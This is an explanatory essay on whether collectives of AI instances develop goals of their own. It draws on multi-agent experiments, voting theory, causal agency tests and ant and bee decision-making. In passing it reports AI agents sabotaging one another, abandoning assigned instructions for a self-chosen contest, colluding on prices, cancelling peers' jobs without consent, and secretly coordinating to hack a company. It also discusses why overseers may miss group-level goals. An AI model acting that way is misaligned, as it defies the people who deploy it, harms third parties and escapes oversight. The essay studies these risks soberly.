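# Where the goals of a collective of AI instances come from

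## Instances, collectives and three kinds of collective goal

A collective of AI instances is a group of running copies of an AI model whose actions affect one another. The copies may exchange messages, edit the same files, vote, or hand each other work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 copies of one Anthropic model that together wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Smaller groups are now an ordinary product feature. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, several named agents split a task, coordinate on a shared message board and submit their work to a verifier.

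The goal of a collective of AI instances may differ from the task it was given, although the people who start the collective usually assume they are the same. Interaction among the members could steer the collective towards something that nobody assigned and that no member would pursue on its own. Determining whether and how this happens requires both empirical evidence and a clear definition of a collective's goal.

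### One model, many instances

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them. Developers adjust the weights during training, and the weights of a given version then stay fixed while the model is in use. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates text in a cycle described in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026). It takes in the tokens so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (typically tens or hundreds of thousands), and turns the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw. That token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats.

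A model's context is the text it takes as input. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model can output a command, such as a web search or a file edit, and the result enters the context for the next round. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own context and task. A thousand instances can use the same weights at once because their work does not change the weights.

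Most of what an instance "remembers" is therefore text that a program has put back into its context. For example, Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that each session in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment with a few dozen agents, opens with a prompt containing the agent's identity, tools, current goal, recent chat and memory file. After 40 actions, the agent has to decide what to add to the memory file, and the next session starts with the updated version.

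AI agents are hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, raises the question of whether an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself results in one agent or seventeen. The copies may share only the weights, the weights and the standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far as well. Counting by instances gives seventeen but doesn't settle whether they behave as one.

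In many deployments, one instance, called the coordinating agent or lead agent, divides the task and starts other instances, its subagents, to do the parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that analyses a user's question, makes a plan and starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent has its own context and receives an objective, an output format, advice on tools and the limits of its task. The subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead could not steer them once they were running. Vague instructions led one subagent to investigate the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

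Other designs connect the members directly. In Martin's team, one lead assigned work to 999 helpers, but all thousand also used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work.

### Why identical copies act differently

In Hydari and Iqbal's notation, θ stands for the weights and S for an instance's state: its goal, the conversation so far, its memory, its tools and its surroundings. The output Y is drawn from a probability distribution P(Y | S, θ). All copies share θ, but their outputs can still differ, either because the same S produces a different draw or because S itself differs. The output then becomes an action, the action brings back an observation, and the observation changes S, so a small difference at one step can grow at the next.

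Chance alone has a large effect on what an agent does. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on software-repair tasks, repeating each set-up ten times. Runs with identical set-ups often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended in different solution strategies. Always choosing the most probable token did not prevent this, because rounding and the way servers batch requests already shift the token scores slightly. On question-answering tasks, Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs. The runs therefore varied, but most of them must have followed a path that another run also took.

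Differences in context probably matter more once instances can see each other's work. In June 2026 thousands of agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they ran, and they used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reconstructed what each agent had in view before it wrote. When an agent chose where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message, it picked an option with a probability close to that option's share of what it could see. The page it was viewing had the most influence on these choices. Context can therefore make copies more alike as well as more different.

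Instances that start with nearly the same context can act strikingly alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a programming project in which 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their separate code branches the same name.

### Forty-five instances and a forum

A second experiment by the same group at Anthropic is a good example of a present-day collective. The researchers started 45 agents, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and gave them all the same prompt, asking them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They also gave the agents a shared forum for coordinating and asked them to review one another's findings. A separate agent, the arbiter, made the final decision on whether a submitted flaw was new and real. Since the prompts were identical, no agent began as leader, and nobody told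 any of them where to look.

The baseline was the more usual method, in which independent agents each examine a different, pre-assigned part of the code and never communicate. Using Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws over 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. The connected group found 266 over 27 million tokens, or about ten per million.

Much of that advantage seems to come from where the agents searched. Roughly half of the group's finds lay outside each project's core directories, to which the researchers had confined the independent agents. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so the connected group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite having four times the budget. The connected group had both a forum and the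 freedom to search anywhere, so the comparison can't separate their effects. That would require a test with 45 agents that could search anywhere but had no forum.

The group organised itself to some extent. Its members built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw, though nobody had asked them to. But this division of labour was a way of pursuing their goal, which was still the one in the prompt. Anthropic points out that this was also an easy case for coordination because no agent depended directly on another's work, so if one missed a flaw, the rest could carry on.

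### Assigned, shared and group-level goals

An instance holds an aim if, when running alone, it acts to achieve it. This need not imply that the instance wants anything as a person does. There are then three distinct kinds of collective goal, and a made-up housing office can illustrate all of them.

An **assigned goal** is an aim that people or a coordinating program give to the whole collective. For example, an office might tell twenty instances to answer its backlog of letters by Friday, and they divide the letters among themselves.

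A **shared goal** is an aim that each member holds for its own reasons and all pursue together. Suppose now that each of the twenty instances represents a different tenant in one building, with instructions to get that tenant's heating repaired. They find each other on a message board and file a joint complaint. If nineteen dropped out, the last would still try to get its tenant's heating repaired.

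A **group-level goal** is an aim that predicts what the collective does but that no member holds when acting alone. For example, instances might rank repair requests, with each one seeing the earlier rankings and slightly favouring whatever ranked high before. Requests from one district gradually rise to the top, and when a clerk moves a few of them down, later instances move them back up. An observer could predict the group's behaviour well by assuming that it was trying to favour that district, yet each instance treats the districts evenly when given a new list and no history.

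The line between the first two kinds does not depend on whether the members' aims have the same content. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) contrast a planner, an executor and a reviewer that exist only to produce a piece of software with traders in a market who each seek profit. The traders' aims may be identical, but each trader would keep pursuing its own even against the interests of the others or of the market. Anthropic's pricing experiments come close to a real example of a shared goal. Between three and eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When every direct channel was removed, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. High prices suited each seller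 for its own reasons, so the result can be explained without giving the group an aim beyond those of its members.

The standard for a group-level goal is prediction. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which develops a formal test, ascribes agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. This does not require a group mind. An outcome that no member planned is not necessarily a group goal, as an episode in the AI Village shows. Agents there were brainstorming uses for a tool that let them ask humans to do physical tasks. One proposed an artwork visible from a satellite, another scaled that down to a scavenger hunt, and within five minutes the plan had grown to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a relay of events across 24 time zones. Kozobarich observes that each addition was sensible given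 the one before, but the plan grew too large and collapsed. Nothing in the episode suggests that the agents would have returned to the larger plan if someone had cut half of it, the way the instances in the housing office returned to their favoured district.

A collective can also move from one kind of goal to another while it runs. Anthropic had three instances of one model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language and at first unaware of the others. They began by sabotaging each other. In several runs with Mythos 5, however, they agreed to hold a performance contest, and the two losers put that shared goal ahead of their instructions by giving up their assigned languages. No person had assigned the contest, and the instances had their own reasons for agreeing to it. The Rust instance, for example, favoured it partly because it expected Rust to win.

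Where an overseer should look depends on which of the three kinds of goal a collective has and what produces it. An overseer can read an assigned goal in the instructions, and examining the members individually should reveal a shared goal but, by definition, not a group-level one. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws the related lesson that safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to the group. Its cases include the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

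### Why compare them with insects

For more than a century, biologists have studied groups that appear to have aims their members lack. An ant colony's queen lays eggs, but neither she nor any other ant can assess what the colony needs and give orders, according to Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants*. Workers respond to what they meet nearby, mostly chemical cues. In some species of the genus *Pheidole*, soldiers give off a substance that inhibits larvae from developing into soldiers. When there are too many soldiers, fewer larvae become soldiers, and when there are too few, the inhibition lifts. The colony returns to a workable proportion of soldiers without any ant counting them.

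A colony can also look as if it is seeking safety. In *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015) simulated a predator by removing about 16 percent of the workers from colonies of rock ants that had better nests within reach. Colonies that lost ants from inside the nest moved out faster than undisturbed colonies, while those that lost scouts outside it moved more slowly and drew back into the nest. A shortage of scouts might explain part of the slowdown, but the researchers think a local rule is more likely, because earlier work had shown that ants near the entrance hold back when nest mates fail to return. If they are right, what looks like the caution of one animal comes from many ants each responding to whether nest mates return.

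A colony regarded in this way is called a **superorganism**. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler introduced the term early in the twentieth century, likening the ant colony to an animal's body and its castes to tissues. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes a passage in which Wheeler could detect no purpose in the colony beyond maintaining itself until it could produce more colonies. Later usage is narrower and based on evolution. In *Revising the Superorganism*, Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019) trace the term's revival to David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober, for whom a colony qualifies if natural selection acts more strongly between colonies than within them. Canciani and colleagues dispute the usual view that local interactions explain everything. They argue that a honeybee colony's organisation also controls its members from above, although the queen does not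 issue commands.

Under the evolutionary definition, comparing insect colonies with AI collectives needs justification. Colonies whose workers reacted badly to predators left fewer descendant colonies, so there is reason to expect the workers' local rules to add up to something that serves the colony. Forty-five instances started for an experiment have no such ancestry. Training shaped the weights they share, but success in training is not the survival of one collective in competition with others. Their interactions may add up to something useful, harmful or nothing in particular. Insect research can still be useful in a narrower way. If ants and instances follow a rule of the same form, such as favouring an option because others already do, findings about how that rule affects a group of ants give predictions to test on a group of instances.

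## How to tell whether a group has a goal of its own

A single decision or outcome isn't enough to show that a collective has a goal, because it doesn't show what the collective would do if circumstances changed. This is true even when most members reject the decision or none of them wanted the outcome.

### A decision that most members reject

Suppose three instances, A, B and C, have to decide whether to ship a piece of code, meaning release it to users. They may ship only if the tests pass and someone has authorised the release. Each looks at the evidence and votes:

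| | Do the tests pass? | Are we authorised? | Should we ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each instance reasons correctly from its own beliefs, yet the majority views contradict one another, because A and B form the majority on the tests, A and C form the majority on authorisation, and only A belongs to both. The code ships if a coordinating program collects votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion itself, but it does not ship if the program collects votes on shipping directly.

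This is the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with a starker case. Three workers who co-own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different condition fails, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has majority support, so voting on the conditions separately would approve the sacrifice. A group's judgement can therefore differ from every member's, even if nobody has misled anyone or conformed to the majority.

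Changing the voting rule does not fully solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent;
- count all members equally;
- treat all questions alike;
- always give the group a consistent position on every question, including whatever follows from its other positions.

A group can avoid inconsistent judgements by voting only on the conditions, but the result may overrule the majority on the conclusion. It can also require a larger majority. With k questions, the group's judgements stay consistent if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. The shipping decision involves three questions, so the threshold is more than two thirds, which in a group of three means everyone. A, B and C don't all agree on any of the questions, so their group would reach no judgement.

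The dilemma does not show that the group has a lasting goal. If someone withdrew the authorisation and all three instances saw this, the same procedure would lead the group to decide not to ship. The votes give no evidence that the group would then seek a new authorisation or hide a failing test.

However, earlier decisions can move a group further from its members' views over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. By September, those promises affect whether it must cut other spending, whatever its members now think of cuts. A shared log could have a similar effect on AI instances. A new instance that reads "tests pass" and "release authorised" as settled facts may conclude that it should ship, although two of the three original voters disagreed. The log gives the group continuity that doesn't depend on any one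 member, but a record of past decisions is not itself a goal.

### Predicting how a group responds to change

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond set a stricter standard. They start from a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. In the main version of their test, something is an agent with a given utility function if it always chooses the action with the highest expected utility in the circumstances. Those circumstances include how actions lead to outcomes, so a researcher can test whether something is such an agent by changing what an action leads to.

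To apply this to a group, the researcher needs two models. The detailed model contains every member and what each responds to. The simple model replaces the members with one decision-maker that has one utility function. The group counts as one agent if the two models give the same predictions, both with no intervention and under each intervention that the researcher has matched across the models.

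An intervention can show whether a group has a goal or only a habit. In the imaginary housing office described earlier, the instances kept moving one district's repair requests up the list. If the office announced that it would now start repairs from the bottom, a group that aimed to get the district's repairs done should begin moving those requests down. Instances that only copied earlier rankings would keep moving them up, and "favours the district" would no longer predict what they do. Either a goal or a habit could explain why they restored the old order after a clerk changed it.

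#### The actor and the critic

The paper's simplest example of a group that passes is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is judged only on accuracy. The actor chooses whichever action the critic scores highest. Neither part maximises reward. The actor would follow the critic's scores even if they were wrong, and the critic does just as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one.

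Made-up numbers show how the two combine. A robot can turn left or right. Turning left takes it to the kitchen 20% of the time and turning right takes it there 90% of the time; otherwise it ends up in the hall. It has an 80% chance of a reward in the kitchen and a 10% chance in the hall. An accurate critic calculates:

- left: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24
- right: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

The actor turns right. Swapping the chances of reward in the two rooms changes the critic's scores to 0.66 for left and 0.17 for right, so the actor turns left. A single agent that maximised reward would have made the same switch. If someone had frozen the critic's scores before the swap, the actor would have kept turning right. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in this one-step setting, the pair matches a single reward-maximiser for any such probabilities.

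An overseer who examined the parts separately could miss this. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* notes that a standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to influence which state the system ends up in. Yet the pair steers towards the rewarding state. Engineers build actor-critic systems to do this, so the example shows that a whole can have an aim its parts lack, but not that such aims arise unplanned.

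#### Why a common aim is not enough

Members with the same aim do not automatically form one agent. In another example from the paper, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, but only 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. When both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both.

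If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to it, both choose 1, and the single-agent model fits. For copies of one AI model with identical instructions, whether the single-agent model fits therefore depends heavily on how each copy reasons about the others.

#### Countries as agents

The same paper includes a simulation in which the voting rule determines how well the single-agent model works. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total each vote on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

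U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens gain from some pollution at home and lose from the world total. The simple model gives each country one utility function of the same form, as if it were a single person.

The researchers then reduced citizens' liking for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in the citizens into a change in each country's utility, and tested it on 500 new ones. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would not change after the intervention.

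| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments give them a reason to be honest. The country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility for its citizens. A sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so the researchers knew in advance that the single-agent model would fit. The 95.0% improvement is therefore mostly a check on their method. The median voting result is more informative because nothing guaranteed a good fit.

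Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. Each decision serves that citizen's goal, so the goal changes with the draw. Part of the prediction error is unavoidable because no fixed prediction can match a random draw. Still, the comparison shows that the same population can act much like a few stable agents or nothing like them, depending on how it combines its members' choices.

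#### The constant-utility objection

One objection is that any behaviour fits some utility function. If all outcomes are equally good, every action is the best available, so even a rock maximises its utility. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, such a description never leads to a false prediction, but it never leads to an informative one either. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it acts differently in at least two sets of circumstances.

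This excludes the rock, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A group that changed its behaviour haphazardly would also satisfy the condition, because all changes are equally good under a constant utility function. Before intervening, an observer also needs to name a utility function that rules out some behaviour. The voting simulation meets this requirement by testing on new interventions and comparing the errors with a baseline.

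Researchers use interventions to study the goals of single agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent had to reach a goal in a grid. Its behaviour stayed consistent when the researchers changed the grid without making the task harder, but irrelevant features that resembled a goal affected it. A group's behaviour may likewise fit a proposed goal only in part. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their own test to groups of language models, for example to check whether two models meant to argue against each other are secretly cooperating, but report no such experiment.

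### When fixed rules rule out a group goal

An overseer would benefit from being able to rule out in advance that a collective will become an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* offers a first proposition for doing this. Its main condition is that every member follows a fixed rule. Such a member can react to what it observes, but its rule stays the same when the consequences of its actions change. For example, a simple thermostat turns on the heater when the room is cold, and it would keep doing so even if someone rewired the heater to blow cold air.

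The proposition also restricts how the researcher can describe the group. Any change in the supposed group agent's circumstances must correspond to a change someone could make in the detailed model. The description also mustn't merge situations that the members respond to differently, because the group might then seem to change its rule when only the mix of situations had changed.

Under these conditions, we can prove that the group fails the requirement for a non-trivial agent. Any two sets of circumstances for the group have matching changes in the detailed model. The members' rules are the same in both cases, so the members respond to the same inputs in the same way, and so does the group. For example, twenty thermostats can keep a building at a steady temperature, but like a single thermostat, they can't change their method when the heaters start cooling.

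Language models are harder to classify. An instance's weights stay fixed while it runs, so in one sense it follows a fixed rule. But it can also switch to another method after an error message shows that its usual one no longer works. Whether it meets the condition depends on whether the researcher treats that message as one more input to an unchanging rule or as what lets the instance adapt to new consequences. The instance adapts either way, so the first description gives an overseer no good reason to worry less.

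### Measuring how tightly a group is integrated

A group can be tested without intervention by analyzing records of what its members did. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used such records to measure whether the members' actions formed an integrated whole.

Ten agents tried to guess numbers that added up to a hidden target. They could not communicate, see one another's guesses or know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical strategies work badly. If all ten always guess the same whole number, their total is a multiple of ten and can never equal a target such as 63. To succeed, some agents have to adjust differently from others.

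Riedl looked for **synergy**, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a third wants to know whether the coins match. Seeing one coin is no help, while seeing both settles the question. One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all members of I(X now; V next)

V is the group's total error, and X is one member's guess relative to an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means that the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the members' guesses do when the information from each guess is added up. If several members provide the same information, the sum counts it more than once, so S can be negative even when there is synergy.

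The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and compared three conditions, with 200 groups in each. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona, including an occupation, personality traits and values. In the third, they received the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the same records, in which any real coordination should disappear.

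Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance on S. About 5% should pass by chance alone, so the measure couldn't identify particular groups as integrated. But when Riedl pooled the groups, the evidence for synergy was very strong, and after a correction for bias the typical score was above zero in all three conditions.

The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect on a second measure, how well the guesses of any three agents jointly predict the group's next error. This measure was close to zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third. However, the best two of the three agents predicted the error about as well as all three, so the groups had become more aligned mostly through links between pairs. Agents also differed more consistently from one another when they had personas, and still more when the instruction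 was added.

These changes did not significantly change how often the groups found the target. Synergy was associated with success only when the agents' behaviour also overlapped. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both different contributions and a common direction. Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, but the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

Synergy is thus evidence about how members' actions fit together, but not about what goal those actions serve. All of Riedl's groups had the assigned goal of hitting the target. In the housing office, by contrast, every instance copies the same ranking, so the group might show little synergy even if it had a goal of its own. To combine the two approaches, researchers could move the target during the game and check whether the more integrated groups follow it more reliably.

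### A shared resource that nobody meant to waste

It is harder to tell whether a group has a goal of its own when its agents serve different users but share one resource. If they waste it and nearly everyone loses, they caused that result together, but it isn't necessarily the group's goal.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one environment, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs; in one case, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens and had 100 million. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator averaged 64%, teams with messaging between agents averaged 30%, and teams without it averaged 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were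 32%, 12% and 2%.

The records suggest more ordinary causes for these scores than a shared wish to waste the budget, though the scores alone could be read that way. As teams with messages grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The lower scores of larger teams were also associated with later starts and, above all, with tokens spent on jobs that never finished. Open conflict doesn't explain the waste either. Agents based on some other models often stopped or shrank their peers' jobs without consent, but those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference.

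If a team did aim at waste, it should find ways around attempts to prevent that waste. Paliskara and colleagues did not set out to test this, but the remedies they tried were such attempts. They added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to create as much value as possible. Claude teams with a lead did better at every size than teams without one. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. The largest teams still fell short, but inactivity is a simpler explanation for this than resistance.

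Small changes also helped in other environments. In a second environment, four users' agents competed to get their code fixes into a software release before a deadline. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. When they had a lead, a known order of priority and a decision to drop the last fix, teams using either model reached 97%. In a third environment, agents placed group orders or bookings, and one user had a special request. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but it was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and made the agent read its messages before checkout. With this change, 73.1% of the cases succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun unchanged. These results do not suggest that the teams were trying to preserve the bad outcome.

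In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler commons. They asked three language models to write strategies for several games, with instructions to favour the group in some strategies and themselves in others. The same models then turned the strategies into code. In one game, n players harvest a shared stock. A restrained player takes 1/(2n) of it each round and a greedy player takes twice as much. If everyone is restrained, half of a full stock remains and grows back completely, but if everyone is greedy, nothing remains and the game is effectively over. If half the players are greedy in every round, the stock shrinks by more than a quarter each time.

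Instructing models to serve the group did not always protect the stock. In groups of 64 made up entirely of strategies Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced under that instruction, welfare reached only 50% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. Because every strategy came from an instruction to serve the group, the poor result isn't evidence of a shared wish to exhaust the stock.

These strategies also come close to the thermostat case. Each is code that can respond to the remaining stock and to how many players showed restraint in the previous round. If someone changed how fast the stock regrew, the code would stay the same. A group of such programs can ruin a resource, but it can't find another way to do so if the old one stops working.

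A population that changes its strategies is a better candidate for having a goal. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of others who earned more. When the users' agents played the harvesting game in groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate and welfare settled at 15%. In groups of four, welfare settled at 91%, and more than half of the users kept group-minded instructions. A population that aimed to exhaust the stock could have done so just as easily in small groups. Users copying higher earners explains both results. With only four players per group, some groups consist entirely of restrained players by chance, and these players earn enough that others copy them.

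Whether the damage was a goal or only an outcome also affects who is answerable for it. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares organisations to AI systems, treating both as non-human agents that pursue goals, and asks whether humans are always responsible for what such agents do. These two studies show no sign of a group agent that could share the blame. The blame therefore falls on the people who wrote the instructions, deployed the agents and decided how they would share the resource.

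## How a colony chooses without a leader

A honeybee swarm or a rock ant colony usually moves into the best home its scouts have found, even though most members see at most one candidate and no leader collects their reports. Biologists know in some detail how this works, so house-hunting is a good case for asking which parts of a collective's goal its members hold and which exist only in the group.

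### Dancing for a new home

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half of the workers, and this swarm of up to 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while several hundred scouts look for a cavity. According to *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006), a first-rate cavity has more than 20 litres of space and a south-facing entrance that is smaller than 30 square centimetres, several metres above the ground and level with the cavity's floor.

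A scout that finds an acceptable cavity returns to the swarm and performs a waggle dance. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back to where she started and repeats the circuit. The length of the run indicates the distance to the site, and its angle indicates the direction. She performs more circuits for a site she judges to be better. After her first visit, she may perform 100 or more for an excellent site but only a dozen or so for a mediocre one.

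The scout then returns to the site several times and dances after each trip, performing about 15 fewer circuits each time. If one bee starts with 90 circuits and another with 30, the first performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits before it stops, and the second performs 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance therefore produces a sevenfold difference in total advertising. In general, a bee that starts with 15k circuits performs 15·k(k + 1)/2 in total, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of circuits in the first dance.

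This steady loss of interest also reduces support for poor sites. The second bee stops dancing after two trips, and soon stops visiting, without having to learn that a better site exists. About 80% of the time, a bee that finishes dancing for a site stops dancing entirely. New supporters therefore come mainly from scouts that have not yet committed to a site. Their number is limited, so the more of them follow dances for the best site, the fewer are left for the others. (Bees can also use stop signals to inhibit rival dancers.)

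A scout recruited by another bee's dance flies to the site, inspects the cavity herself and dances for it only if she also finds it worthwhile. A scout who overrates a poor cavity can therefore send others to it but can't make them advertise it. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, the swarm prepares to leave.

In one swarm in July 1997, the scouts danced for a total of 16 hours over three days to choose a site. During the first half, they reported all 11 sites they would consider, and no site dominated. In the last few hours, every dance was for the same site.

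Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, tested whether swarms choose the best site, partly to clarify how far a swarm can be regarded as a single organism. They took several swarms to an island off the coast of Maine with almost no trees, so the bees had to rely on the nest boxes provided. Four boxes had a mediocre 15 litres of space and one had 40. Nearly all the swarms chose the large box, although scouts never found it first, so an early lead can't explain the result.

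### Leading nestmates one at a time

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, which includes the rock ants mentioned earlier, live in small cavities such as rock crevices and hollow acorns. When their nest breaks, scouts search for a new one and examine features such as its brightness, height and entrance. A scout that accepts a nest goes home and leads one nestmate to it in what biologists call a tandem run. The follower judges the nest for herself and may then lead others. Once enough ants are in the new nest, the scouts start carrying the queen, the brood and the remaining workers there, which is much faster than tandem runs.

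Bees and ants thus turn a site's quality into support in different ways. Almost every scout bee that discovers a site dances for it, and she dances longer if the site is better. An ant either recruits or keeps searching, and she does not recruit faster or for longer to a better nest. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, suggest that suitable cavities may be rarer for bees, which would make it risky to reject one outright.

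### Preventing ants from comparing nests

Neither process requires any animal to compare two homes. But some scouts do visit several, and the rest of the colony might follow those scouts' choices. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (Robinson, Feinerman and Franks, 2014) tested this possibility with automatic doors.

The researchers attached a tiny radio tag to every worker in six rock ant colonies. They then destroyed each colony's nest by removing its lid and offered the colony two new nests. They made one darker with a red filter, because rock ants prefer darker nests. A tag reader at each entrance identified arriving ants and opened a door for them. Once an ant had entered one nest, the other nest's door stayed closed to her until the colony had started carrying nestmates. Each colony also went through a control trial, a week earlier or later,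 in which both doors opened for every ant.

When the ants couldn't compare, four colonies moved into the dark nest and two split between the nests. In the control trials, three chose the dark nest and three split. In both conditions, no colony chose the poor nest, and the median time until carrying began was 38 minutes.

All the splits happened in the three colonies whose new nests were only 10 centimetres apart. The doors probably contributed, because a follower had to wait seven seconds after her leader went in. Only 3 of 10 followers then entered the nest their leaders had brought them to, compared with 12 of 14 when the nests were 45 centimetres apart.

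Six colonies are too few to rule out a modest effect on speed or accuracy. Comparison also seems to have been rare in the control trials, where only 13 of 115 active ants entered both nests, so the doors mostly kept ants from information that few would have gathered anyway. Still, four colonies chose the better nest before any ant had been inside both, so individual comparison isn't necessary.

Visscher and Camazine had already done a similar experiment with swarms, reported in *Collective decisions and cognition in bees* (1999). They removed the scouts that had visited both of two nest boxes, about 18% of all scouts, and the swarms still chose without delay. But the boxes were equally good, so comparing them would have been of little use.

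The tags also showed that similar numbers of ants visited the dark nest in both conditions. The doors mainly affected ants that found the poor nest first. If these ants then tried to enter the good nest and failed, they made 4.3 further visits on average, compared with 2.3 if they got in. The ants that failed to get in kept searching, as they would if they judged each nest against a fixed standard.

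### A rule that needs no memory

Robinson and colleagues had proposed such a standard in their 2011 paper. Under their threshold rule, an ant accepts a nest and starts recruiting if it seems good enough, and otherwise keeps searching. She doesn't need to remember the nests she has rejected. In symbols, she accepts if

b + ε > a

where b is the nest's quality, ε is her error in judging it and a is her own threshold. In the researchers' simulations, thresholds vary from ant to ant around an average of 5, with a standard deviation of 1. Errors average zero and have the same spread. A good nest has a quality of 6 and a poor one a quality of 4. An ant picked at random then has a 76% chance of accepting the good nest on a visit and a 24% chance of accepting the poor one.

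These numbers are arbitrary, but they show how a colony can rank nests even if no ant ranks them. Suppose 100 scouts go out and 50 find each nest first. On average, 38 accept the good nest and 12 accept the poor one. The good nest starts with about three times as many recruiters as the poor one, and the ants they recruit apply the same rule. The 50 ants that have accepted neither nest keep searching and may still find the good one.

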